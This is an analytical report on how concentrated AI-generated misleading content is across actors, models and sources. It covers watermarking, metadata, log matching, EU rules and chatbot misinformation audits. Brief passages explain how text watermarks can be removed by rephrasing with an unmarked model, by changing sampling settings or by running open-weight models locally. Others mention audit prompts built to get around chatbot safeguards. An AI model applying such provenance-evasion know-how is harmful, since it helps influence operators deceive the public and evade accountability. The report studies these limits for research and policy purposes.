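Requiring two kinds of evidence greatly reduces false links if the two are independent. If each wrongly links one pair in 500, both will wrongly link only one pair in 250,000, which leaves about two false links among the 1,000 accounts. But the two kinds of evidence often aren't independent. Customers of the same reseller may share a network address, a payment card and a set of instructions, so a match on all three may show only that the accounts came from the same reseller.

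Correctly linking accounts to one group can still lead to a wrong count of offenders. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were using Claude to build software for attack drones, but eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. A marketing agency could easily show the same pattern, with one employee writing fake news and eight writing brochures. Counting all nine accounts as offenders would exaggerate the harm, and including the brochures in the agency's total output would make the agency look less deceptive than the one employee is.

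A provider can't eliminate these errors, but it could show how much they matter by calculating concentration twice, first using only the links it is nearly certain of, then adding the probable ones. If the ten heaviest actors produce 30% of the misleading output in the first calculation and 35% in the second, the uncertainty hardly matters. If the second figure is 80%, the result depends mostly on the investigators' judgement about the probable links.

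### Why the published cases don't give a share

The case reports show that single actors can produce a great deal of misleading output, but nobody has published the total needed to calculate their share.

More cases of the same kind wouldn't help much, because Anthropic selects notable cases rather than typical ones. Someone who uses Claude to write one fake review will never be the subject of a case study, even if a million people do the same. A reader who knows only the case reports will naturally assume that misleading output comes from organised operations. That may be true, but the selection of cases would create the same impression if it weren't.

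How investigators find cases also affects which ones appear in the records. The Central African case began with a tip from a group that investigates Russian mercenaries, and the Kenyan one with a tip from OpenAI. Most of the others came from Anthropic's own detection systems and investigations. Anthropic uses what it learns from each case to improve detection, so it is probably more likely to catch operations that resemble earlier ones than unfamiliar ones.

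Anthropic found only one Claude account in each of five of the nine operations, but this finding needs similar caution. Its account counts are minimums, because any accounts it failed to link to an operation would look like separate customers. Most influence operations may still use a single account. OpenAI's Chinese cases can't be used to check this, because OpenAI reports only "clusters" of accounts without saying how many each contained.

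### Millions of bans

Providers' transparency reports cover many more accounts but give very little detail about each. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026 update). Even if all 41 accounts from the influence cases were among those 11.4 million, they would be fewer than four in every million.

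One organisation can hold thousands of fraudulent accounts, so a few large resellers could add many bans. The nearly eightfold rise in six months therefore doesn't mean there were eight times as many offenders, and the published figures don't show how many actors were behind the 11.4 million.

Anthropic's ban totals also don't show what the accounts did. Anthropic may ban people for what they generate, for breaking its commercial terms, or for using Claude from a country where it isn't available, so the total could include someone in Russia who made only harmless requests.

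Some of the bans were mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of all bans. Neither percentage is a reliable error rate, because people who set up thousands of throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal, and an innocent customer may switch to another chatbot instead.

### Who uses AI the most

Studies of API traffic, by contrast, cover every request, including harmless ones, but not what anyone wrote. In the year of traffic that Nixon and colleagues studied, users averaged about 19,400 requests each. Most users sent relatively few, so a small group must have sent far more than the average. Even many popular models got most of their requests from relatively few users.

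Much of this traffic must come from programs. About half of all repeat requests arrived within a tenth of a second of the same user's previous request to the same model, which is faster than anyone can type.

Nixon and colleagues don't report what share of requests came from the top 1% of users, but they have released the full data with an anonymous label for each user, so anyone could calculate it. That share would be a useful baseline for comparing misleading output with use in general. The data contain no prompts or replies, so they can't be used to measure misleading output itself.

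Public collections of chatbot conversations contain the text but identify users poorly. WildChat, one of the largest, gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for permission to publish their conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses a version with 4.8 million conversations, has to tell users apart by scrambled internet addresses, even though a whole university may share one address and one person may use several.

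To reduce this problem, the researchers removed addresses connected with more than three countries, states or languages, and any address with more than 161 conversations. They also left out data from September 2024 onwards, which contained huge bursts of near-identical requests for jobs such as translation. These choices were sensible for a study of how people talk to chatbots, but they remove the users who matter for measuring concentration, including anyone running an automated publishing program.

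*ShareChat* (2025) used software to detect toxic language, such as insults and threats, in about 104,000 conversations from five chatbot platforms. Depending on the detection method, 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations contained a toxic reply from the model. The share of toxic conversations ranged from roughly 3–4% on Perplexity to 11–13% on Grok. The study reports these rates by conversation and platform rather than by user, so it is unclear whether a few people were responsible for most of the toxic conversations. The rates also don't measure how often answers were misleading, since a polite answer can be false.

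Neither kind of data can substitute for a provider's own records. A provider could publish the shares of misleading output that come from its top 10, 100 and 1,000 actors without revealing any prompts or names. It would have to keep the text long enough to check a sample, and its customers would have to accept that somebody might read it.

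## Tracing published content back to a model or customer from outside

Someone outside the AI companies who finds the fake article about the mayor has only the text, the website's address and perhaps an image. She can't see prompts, billing details or account records. Six methods could help her partly trace the article to its producer.

| Method | Whose help she needs | Most specific producer it usually identifies |
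|---|---|---|
| AI-or-human detector | Nobody's | None, only that AI was probably involved |
| Watermark | The provider's | The company behind the model, or its family of models |
| Signed metadata | Nobody's, if the file still has it | The provider, sometimes the model version |
| Identifying a model by its style | Nobody's | A family of models |
| Clustering websites | Nobody's | The actor who runs the sites |
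| Matching text against logs | The provider's | The customer account or API key |

Only log matching can trace content to an API key, and no outsider can do it without the provider's cooperation. Outside evidence can therefore help rank models by how much misleading output they produce, but it can rarely be used to rank customers.

### AI-or-human detectors

Detectors like the one Chen and colleagues trained on tweets look for patterns typical of AI writing, some of which an attentive reader can spot. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), AI models often use the word "quietly" and sentences built like "this isn't X, it's Y".

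So few of the texts on X were AI-made that even a detector that did well in tests may have been wrong about most of the texts it flagged. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) wrote *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's guide for companies that have to mark AI output. They judged that methods for recognising unmarked AI content were not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements. Rewriting a text, or asking the model to imitate a particular person, probably makes detection harder still.

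### Watermarks in text

A language model writes roughly one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. Readers notice nothing, but whoever holds the key can check whether the word choices agree with it more often than they would by chance. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

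A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose a text has n places where two words were equally good, and the key favours one of them each time. Unmarked text agrees with the key about half the time, with a standard deviation of 0.5√n. If a marked text still agrees at 70% of the places after some editing, its distance from chance, in standard deviations, is:

z = (0.7n − 0.5n) / (0.5√n) = 0.4√n

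A test that wrongly flags only 0.1% of unmarked texts needs a z-score of about 3.1, which takes about 60 such places. A news article may well have that many, but a tweet won't. The EU code exempts very short text and requires watermarks only above 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), a threshold the drafters discussed with major providers, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

This limit matters because many influence operations post short comments. An investigator could get around it by testing all of an account's posts as one text, so twenty tweets with ten places each would give her 200. But this works only if the account posts mostly AI text from the same company's models, because other text dilutes the signal.

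Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, notes that moderate to heavy rephrasing with another, unmarked model would also remove it, though the text might get worse. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the watermark in several older Claude models may be unreliable when someone changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, which is easier than rewriting the text. Someone running an automated publishing program through the API may change those settings for reasons other than hiding the text's source.

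A positive watermark result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. If a journalist writes an accurate article and has Claude translate it, the translation carries the watermark. The watermark is the same whether the customer used Claude through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so it doesn't show which company sold the access.

### What a watermark test reveals about a million posts

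Anthropic gives no error rates for its watermark, so the rates in this example are hypothetical. Suppose 2% of a million posts come from one provider, and its watermark test finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The test would flag 18,000 of the provider's 20,000 posts and 980 of the other 980,000, so about 95% of the flagged posts would be the provider's.

The investigator can also estimate how many posts the test missed, using the same correction as for labelling errors:

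(18,980 − 0.001 × 1,000,000) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 20,000

If she did this for every provider and had people check the claims in a sample of each provider's posts, she could estimate how much misleading output each provider's models had produced.

She would still know nothing about the customers. One customer could have produced all 20,000 posts, or 20,000 customers could have produced one each, so the largest customer's share could be anything from 0.005% to 100%.

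The test is also much less reliable for a small provider. If only 1,000 of the million posts came from it, the test would correctly flag 900 of them and wrongly flag 999 others. An investigator who ran ten providers' tests, each with a false-flag rate of 0.1%, would wrongly flag about 1% of the human-written posts.

Rankings can also mislead when detection rates differ between providers. If two providers' models each wrote 20,000 misleading posts, but one provider's test detected 90% of them and the other's detected 45%, the first provider would seem twice as bad because its watermark worked better. Correcting for this requires comparable detection rates, but Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that common benchmarks don't exist yet.

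### Signed metadata in files

Images and other files can carry a note about where they came from. The main standard for these notes is C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), and camera makers and photo-editing software use it too. The provider's system writes the note and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the note.

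False positives should therefore be rare unless someone steals the signing key. But Claude's note shows only that Claude made or processed the file. To discredit a genuine photograph, someone could perhaps have an AI system convert it to another format, which would give it a valid AI credential.

Missing metadata is a much bigger problem. Taking a screenshot or re-saving the file can remove it, and plain text has nowhere to store it.

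Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to record the names of the company and the AI system, and allow them to add the model version. The code also requires a timestamp where the system has a clock, which may help identify the customer. Suppose a provider's customers generate 10 million images a day, or about 116 a second. A timestamp accurate to the second would narrow the search to about 116 images. If a fake news site published three such images, the provider could look for accounts that made an image in each of those three seconds, and would probably find only one. The provider would need a record of when each account made its requests, but not the images themselves. An outsider who has the timestamps would still need the provider to do the search.

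### Identifying the model by its style

When a text has no mark, an investigator can train software on samples from several models to identify which one the text most resembles. The software can choose only among those models, so it would assign text from a customised model missing from the samples to the closest match. Models that companies train on Claude's replies may also pick up some of Claude's habits, so a text in Claude's style could come from a competitor's model.

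Attribution errors can distort rankings even when the software is usually right. Suppose one model wrote 960 of 1,000 articles and four others wrote 10 each, and the software is right 95% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly across the other models. It would wrongly assign 48 of the first model's 960 articles, 12 to each of the other four. More than half of the articles credited to each of those four would then actually be the first model's.

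The EU code lets providers restrict the results of such methods to verified experts. Even a perfect result would identify only the model, not the customer, and a model may have millions of users.

### Clustering websites

An investigator can also look for the person running the websites instead of the model that wrote the text. Shared hosting or close registration dates can help identify the operator, as with the French agency's network, and so can a shared advertising account or page template. In one scam that OpenAI investigated, the operators posed as at least six fictitious law firms and sometimes used the same invented lawyers at several of them, so a search for the lawyers' names could have connected those firms.

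A shared advertising account is much stronger evidence that two sites have the same owner than a shared server is. One server may host thousands of unrelated sites, but few people would send their advertising income to a stranger's account. Actors can avoid these links by setting up each site separately, which takes more time and money the more sites they have. It is hard to measure how often these attributions are wrong because investigators rarely learn who owned the sites.

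An investigator can combine clustering with a watermark test, since clustering alone doesn't show whether the actor used AI. If 9,500 of the 18,980 flagged posts in the earlier example came from one cluster of sites, a single actor probably accounted for about half the total. This is the closest an outsider can come to measuring concentration by actor, and it doesn't require knowing which API keys the actor used. It would miss any actor whose sites the investigator failed to connect.

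### Matching text against a provider's logs

A provider that stores its models' replies can search them for a published text. To find exact copies, it only needs to store a hash of each reply, which is a short code calculated from the text. But changing a single comma changes the hash, so to find edited copies, the provider has to keep the replies themselves and look for long runs of shared words.

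A match can identify the account or key that requested the text. OpenAI traced material from ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin, to Rybar's own social media accounts and to X and Telegram accounts with no visible connection to it. Some of those accounts appeared to be in different parts of the world, so an outsider would have had little reason to suspect a common source.

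Matches can also be misleading. Thousands of customers may have received the same short phrase. And if someone pastes a published article into a chatbot to fix its spelling, the reply will be almost identical to the article, so the provider has to check that its log entry is older than the publication. Even a correct match only identifies an account, which may belong to a reseller or the victim of a theft.

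Often there is no log to search. The EU code makes logging optional, and providers that log under it must record only outputs, let customers control how long the log is kept, and delete it once it has served its purpose. The code also states that it creates no general commitment to keep prompts. A provider may be able to use such a log to confirm that its system produced a text, but not to identify for whom.

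### Could a mark include a customer code?

There is no great technical obstacle to tracing published content to a customer. A provider could add an account number to an image's metadata, which would take up a few characters. For text, it could give each customer a separate watermark key and test a published article against every key.

This needs longer texts, because checking more keys produces more false matches. With a million customers and a false-flag rate of 0.1% per key, every human-written article would match about 1,000 customers. To reduce that to one false match per 100 articles, the rate would have to be one in 100 million per key. In the simplified example above, z would have to reach 5.6 instead of 3.1, which takes about 200 word choices instead of 60, so this method could identify the customer behind a long article but not a tweet.

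The main difficulty is privacy. Suppose a nurse uses a chatbot to polish a signed letter to a newspaper and, later, an anonymous complaint about her hospital. If both texts contain the same customer code, anyone who can read it can link the complaint to her signed letter, even if the code doesn't include her name.

A provider could avoid this by putting a different random code in every reply and keeping a private record of which customer received each code. Outsiders then couldn't link the nurse's texts, and the provider could look her up only if, say, a court ordered it. But hackers could steal the record, or a less scrupulous government could demand it. Researchers also couldn't use these codes to measure concentration, because counting each customer's output requires codes that link their texts, and those would expose the customers.

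Providers and regulators have so far favoured privacy. Anthropic states that nothing in its watermark can identify a user, an organisation or a chat. The EU code encourages providers to leave privacy-sensitive and business-sensitive information out of the metadata. In comments on a draft of the code, the human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) said that information about tools, models and operations should be mandatory, while data that can be traced to individuals should be protected by default. The final code left even the information about tools, models and operations mostly optional.

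WITNESS's distinction seems sensible. Mandatory information about models would make it easier to rank them, with little loss of privacy. Customer codes would mostly expose people who don't try to hide, because a determined deceiver could strip the mark or use a stolen key.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so the duty now covers them too. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

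The code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission stresses that the duty is mandatory. Signatories generally have to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, though plain text needs only a watermark. Fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each provider's detector in turn, according to IPTC, the news industry's standards body. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes one option, a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

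Article 50 also requires those who publish using AI systems to label deepfakes. The same duty applies to AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The marketing agency in the mayor example would have to label its article, but it is unlikely to do so.

The Commission's July 2026 guidelines exempt translations from marking, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Claude marks its translations anyway, but other providers don't have to mark theirs, so whether translated propaganda has a watermark may depend on which model the translator chose.

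Neither the marking duty nor the code requires a mark that identifies the customer. The closest rule requires AI agents that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. This disclosure would identify the actor, at least when the actor obeys the law.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect at the start of August. Maxwell's *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes it as requiring embedded data in AI-generated images and audio. The act originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. An amendment removed that threshold on 30 September with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), so small providers must now comply too.

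### What open-weight models leave untraceable

Watermarks and metadata depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Claude's kind of text watermark is added by the software that picks each word, without retraining the model, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can use software that leaves it out. They can also leave out metadata, and no provider has a log of their requests.

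The law has limited effect here. Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems rather than models, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, so it covers a chatbot built on a downloadable model but not necessarily the model itself. Open-source systems are not exempt. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish open-weight models, are not on the European Commission's list of signatories, but the duty to mark output binds non-signatories too.

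Some of the missing output may come from very heavy producers. OpenAI reported that the Chinese operation that ran models locally appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. A ranking of models based on watermarks and metadata would probably miss all the text it generated locally. An investigator might recognise the model's style, but anybody can download the model, so that would barely narrow the search. She would have to find the operation by linking its fake accounts.

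## When widely used chatbots repeat false claims

Even a perfect trace of a false answer often leads to someone who only asked a chatbot a question. But a few popular assistants handle most questions, so most false answers probably come from them. Each assistant's share depends on how many people use it and how often it is wrong.

### Volume times error rate

If an assistant gives v answers and a proportion e of them are false, it gives v × e false answers. Its share of all false answers is that number divided by the total for all n assistants:

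share of assistant i = vᵢeᵢ / (v₁e₁ + v₂e₂ + … + vₙeₙ)

The table applies this to three invented assistants that give 1,000 answers between them.

| Assistant | Share of traffic | Error rate | False answers | Share of false answers | Share of false answers ÷ share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 35 | 41% | 0.6 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 20 | 24% | 1.2 |
| C | 10% | 30% | 30 | 35% | 3.5 |

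Assistant A gives the largest number of false answers even though it is the most accurate. Assistant C handles a tenth of the traffic but gives over a third of the false answers. The last column shows the same ratio used for API keys, which here equals the assistant's error rate divided by the average error rate of 8.5%.

A more accurate chatbot can easily give more false answers than a less accurate one if it has much more traffic. A has seven times C's traffic, so C would need an error rate more than seven times A's to give more false answers.

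### How often assistants get the news wrong

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest comparisons. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers to news questions in 14 languages. Radiodays Europe reports that 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. In May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis had died, one assistant still named him as the pope.

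Many of these problems weren't false claims. The EBU attributes Gemini's result largely to poor sourcing. It found major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20% of all answers.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary by DW, one of the broadcasters, reports an overall rate of 45%. This equals the simple average of the four assistants' rates, which weights Perplexity and ChatGPT equally regardless of how many people use each. If all four received the same number of news questions, Gemini would account for 42% of the problem answers. But ChatGPT would give more problem answers than Gemini if it received more than 2.1 times as many news questions, even though its rate is less than half of Gemini's.

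The EBU sees some improvement since an earlier BBC study, though the two studies aren't directly comparable. No 2026 follow-up appears to exist, so the rates describe assistants that their makers have since replaced.

### Audits that start from a false claim

NewsGuard's audits are more recent, but they use a very different kind of question. Its researchers take claims from the company's catalogue of provably false ones, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). TechBriefly (2025) reports that each audit uses ten claims and that the researchers put each claim to every chatbot in three ways. One prompt is neutral, one assumes that the claim is true, and one imitates deliberate misuse by trying to get around the chatbot's safety measures.

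The ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Between those dates, AI companies let their chatbots search the web and made them decline fewer questions. Axios reports that both changes improved some answers but also spread more misinformation. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots at "more than 28%" in January 2026. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May 2026 but releases the report only to people who fill in a form.

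Ten claims are too few to rank most of the chatbots. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of answers and Gemini in 16.67%, according to The Decoder. With 30 prompts per chatbot, the difference is three answers versus five, which could easily be chance. Perplexity went from no false answers to almost half in a year, a change too large to dismiss as chance.

In July 2026, NPR worked with NewsGuard on a test that left out the prompts that imitate misuse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, each turned into one neutral and one leading question. Six chatbots debunked the narratives in about three-quarters of their answers. In 12 of 180 answers, the chatbots did not challenge the narrative at all, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda,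 NPR test finds*. The remaining answers, nearly a fifth, were muddled. The error rate is about 7% or about 25%, depending on whether muddled answers count as errors.

For comparison, the first page of search results contained only false information in 18 of 120 searches (15%). Bing's AI summaries did worse still, failing to debunk the narrative in most cases where a summary appeared. But they appeared for fewer than half of the queries, which limited the number of false answers they gave.

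Another recent test, by the Institute of the Estonian Language, asked 60 models 75 questions about Russian propaganda. Claude models scored highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models*. A Claude model also graded the answers. Disinformation experts validated its grading, but a grader from a company with no model in the test would have been better.

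### Guessing when the model doesn't know

A chatbot can also make up a false answer that nobody planted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of the knowledge stored in the models themselves, covering more than 40 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

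In autumn 2026, the three lowest rates in Artificial Analysis's table were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Cohere's Command A+.

Even among these three, the highest rate is more than three times the lowest, but the rate doesn't account for how many questions each model answers correctly. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 14% of the rest, so it gives wrong answers to 1.4% of all questions. A model that answers only 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest gives wrong answers to 2.4%. The second model has the lower rate but is more likely to mislead the person asking.

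### Why none of these rates fits the formula

The error rate in the formula must be measured on the questions that each assistant's own users ask. The EBU's journalists asked about news, NewsGuard asks about known falsehoods, and Artificial Analysis asks hard questions that test the limits of a model's knowledge. Most people use chatbots for many other things. Google made this objection when it told NPR that the test queries were "rare".

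Suppose 100 of every million questions concern a false claim of the kind NewsGuard tests, and an assistant repeats the claim 28% of the time. It would give 28 false answers to those questions, and about 10,000 more if only 1% of its other answers contain an error. Doubling the rate in the NewsGuard audit would raise the total by about 0.3%. These figures are invented, but nobody outside the companies has the real ones.

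The error rate on rare questions can still matter, since a false answer about a war may do more harm than a wrong recipe. But it can't show which assistant gives the most false answers. The only direct way to find out is to check a random sample of each assistant's real conversations and multiply the error rate in that sample by the assistant's total number of answers.

### The Pravda network

Some false answers repeat claims from web pages that the model saw in training or found online while answering. If many of these claims came from a few publishers, misleading output could be concentrated by publisher even if it were spread evenly across assistants.

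The best-known suspected source is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which has about 150 websites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day.

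NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argued that the network publishes its articles to influence AI models rather than human readers, a tactic called LLM (large language model) grooming. It found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of answers.

Even if that figure is right, it is a share of the answers to questions about Pravda's own claims, so it doesn't show what share of all the false claims that chatbots repeat came from Pravda. A claim could also be attributed either to Pravda or to the state broadcaster that first ran the story, much as a link could be credited to the person who retweeted it or the person who first posted it.

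### Manipulation or missing sources?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer a rival explanation based on data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. If someone asks about an obscure laboratory that only Pravda has written about, an assistant with web search will find Pravda, whether or not anybody tried to manipulate the assistant.

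To test this, the researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 prompts in April 2025, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, five matched very specific Pravda stories, and three concerned broad claims that reputable outlets had already debunked. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 of those answers were responses to the ten specific prompts.

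Differences in method explain part of the gap between 5% and NewsGuard's one-third. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, using obscure prompts that evade safety filters, and counting chatbots as having repeated claims that they had flagged as disinformation.

Their own sample is smaller than it looks, though. Except with Gemini, repeating a prompt only changed whether the answer supported the false claim 3–4% of the time, so 32 answers to one prompt are far from 32 independent tests. Copilot gave almost all the answers that cited Pravda. There were only three broad prompts, so the contrast between broad and specific claims is based on very few topics.

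The two explanations are also compatible. Flooding the web with propaganda should work best on topics that nobody else covers, so finding Pravda citations only on those topics doesn't rule out grooming. The researchers reply that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas someone trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche topics. That is a fair point about the network's strategy, but 10,000 articles a day will fill many data voids even if the network isn't targeting them.

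A government can also create the gap by restricting what is published. *TildeOpen LLM* points out that Russian law suppresses reporting that contradicts the official line, so the Russian-language web tends to give only the state's view on those topics. Its developers filter known propaganda sites out of their training data for this reason.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) shows how bad answers can get when reliable coverage is missing. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers on false or contested claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Not all of these repetitions were misleading, because Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of them and Mistral in 20%. Multiplying GDI's percentages shows that Claude presented the claim as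 true in about 20% of its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

Evidence on fact-checking also suggests that missing sources matter. In *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, four models gave 2,268 answers about 63 fabrications from influence operations. They rejected 93% of those that an accredited fact-checker had debunked, but 76% of the others. Overall, only 3% of answers repeated the disinformation, and another 16% left it unclear whether the claim was true.

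The difference between 93% and 76% may not be entirely due to the fact-checks, because fact-checkers tend to pick prominent claims, which other reliable outlets probably covered too. Publishing a correction also doesn't always stop models from repeating a claim. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it published its own articles on the claims.

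### Do a few sources supply most of what assistants repeat?

Nobody appears to have measured this. Doing so would require tracing a broad sample of false answers back to their sources, but most existing studies start with a known source and check whether its claims appear in chatbots' answers.

The think tank Demos tested five models on the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, and analysed 3,000 answers, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once, and 16.6% of the answers could have served its propaganda, Euronews (2026) reports. One source can therefore affect several companies' assistants at once, although the questions were again about the source's own claims.

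In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda site as evidence, although all the prompts concerned claims the Pravda network had spread. The other 17 may have relied on other websites that carried the same stories, on training data, or on nothing at all.

Counting citations wouldn't reliably show where false claims come from, because citations can be missing or wrong. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing anything, so the researchers had to read the answers to see which sources it had used. In the NPR test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine, so a count by cited source would have wrongly listed Le Point as its origin.

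Concentration by source needs a baseline, just as concentration by customer does. Abu-Fadel mentions research in which chatbots drew their citations from a fairly small group of British publishers. If assistants rely on a few outlets for accurate news, it wouldn't be surprising if they also relied on a few for falsehoods.

The answer may well differ by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched state media outlets to a large collection of web pages used for AI training and found that state media made up 17.8% of the Uyghur text. Not everything a state outlet publishes is false, but a government has more influence over a model's training data when there is little other text in the language. Alyukov et al. and NPR tested in English, where this kind of concentration is probably weakest.

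### Does "superspreader" fit?

There is a reasonable case for calling some popular assistants superspreaders. A few assistants probably give most of the false answers, and one error in a popular assistant can mislead people all over the world. A publisher whose claims turn up in several assistants looks even more like a superspreader, especially if it set out to put them there.

An assistant's lack of intent isn't a good reason to reject the word "superspreader". The SARS patients who were called superspreaders didn't mean to infect others, and nobody knows why the supersharers of 2020 shared what they did.

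A better reason is that false claims spread differently through chatbots than on social media. Someone who sees a false tweet can retweet it with one click. A chatbot's answer goes to one reader, who has to copy it elsewhere before anyone else sees it, and the next person to ask may get a different answer. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russia had not, but the answers ranged from saying there was no evidence of a capture to stating confidently that it had happened. Many false answers from a chatbot are therefore more like separate mistakes with a common cause than one widely viewed post.

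The effect of removing the heaviest producer also matters. When Twitter suspends a supersharer, other users don't necessarily start sharing fake news in their place. But people who lose a chatbot will probably take their questions to another one. If the invented assistant A shut down and its users moved to B and C in proportion to their current traffic, the number of false answers per 1,000 would rise from 85 to about 167. Calling A a superspreader would be misleading, because it gives fewer false answers than its traffic would predict. The label fits C better, because C gives 3.5 times its expected share.

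Finally, a provider can correct an assistant for all its users at once. After NPR told Microsoft which queries had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Both companies were fixing individual queries that journalists had reported, which is much easier than making an assistant reliable on topics nobody has checked.

Removing bad sources is a more general remedy, but the first results are mixed. NewsGuard reports that two of its datasets "completely eliminated" false claims from answers about a set of Russian falsehoods, though it has a commercial interest in that result. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which cut the number of answers drawing on those sites from 30 out of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly changed, going from 10 to 13. The sample is too small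 to rule out an effect, but if other sites carry the same claims, blocking the heaviest publisher may change an assistant's sources without changing its answers.

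## Comparing output with audience

OpenAI traced six tweets from a single ChatGPT prompt to six X accounts, and named the Russian operation behind them "Fish Food". The tweets had very different audiences. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

Each of the six accounts posted one tweet from the batch, but the top account got more than 2,600 times as many views as the bottom one. Counting by the ChatGPT account that requested the tweets instead gives a single producer with all of the output and views.

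A producer's total views equal its number of items multiplied by the average views per item. Views per item vary so much that a very heavy producer may rank far down by audience. The French agency's 8,913 articles would have needed to average 17 views each to match that one tweet.

### Was it the text or the account?

Popular and unpopular tweets usually differ in many ways, but these six all came from the same model, prompt and operator. AI authorship therefore can't explain why one did thousands of times better than another. The most likely explanation is that the top account had about 725 times as many followers as the bottom one, and OpenAI reaches the same conclusion.

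Nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random, so the operator may have saved the best one for the biggest account. The texts also differed, and even tweets from the same account can get very different numbers of views. OpenAI gives follower counts for only the top and bottom accounts, so we can't check whether the other four fit the pattern. Follower counts also don't explain all of the difference in views, because the top tweet got about 0.25 views per follower and the bottom one 0.07.

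Above all, there were no human-written tweets to compare with. These six would differ from each other in the same way whether AI-written tweets generally got half as many views as human-written ones or twice as many. To find out which kind gets more views, researchers would have to post both at random from the same accounts.

### Misleading posts that X's users corrected

In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs compared AI-made misleading posts on X with other misleading posts. They used posts from January 2023 to January 2025 with a Community Note that other users had rated helpful. They used a language model to classify, based on each note, whether the post contained AI-made content.

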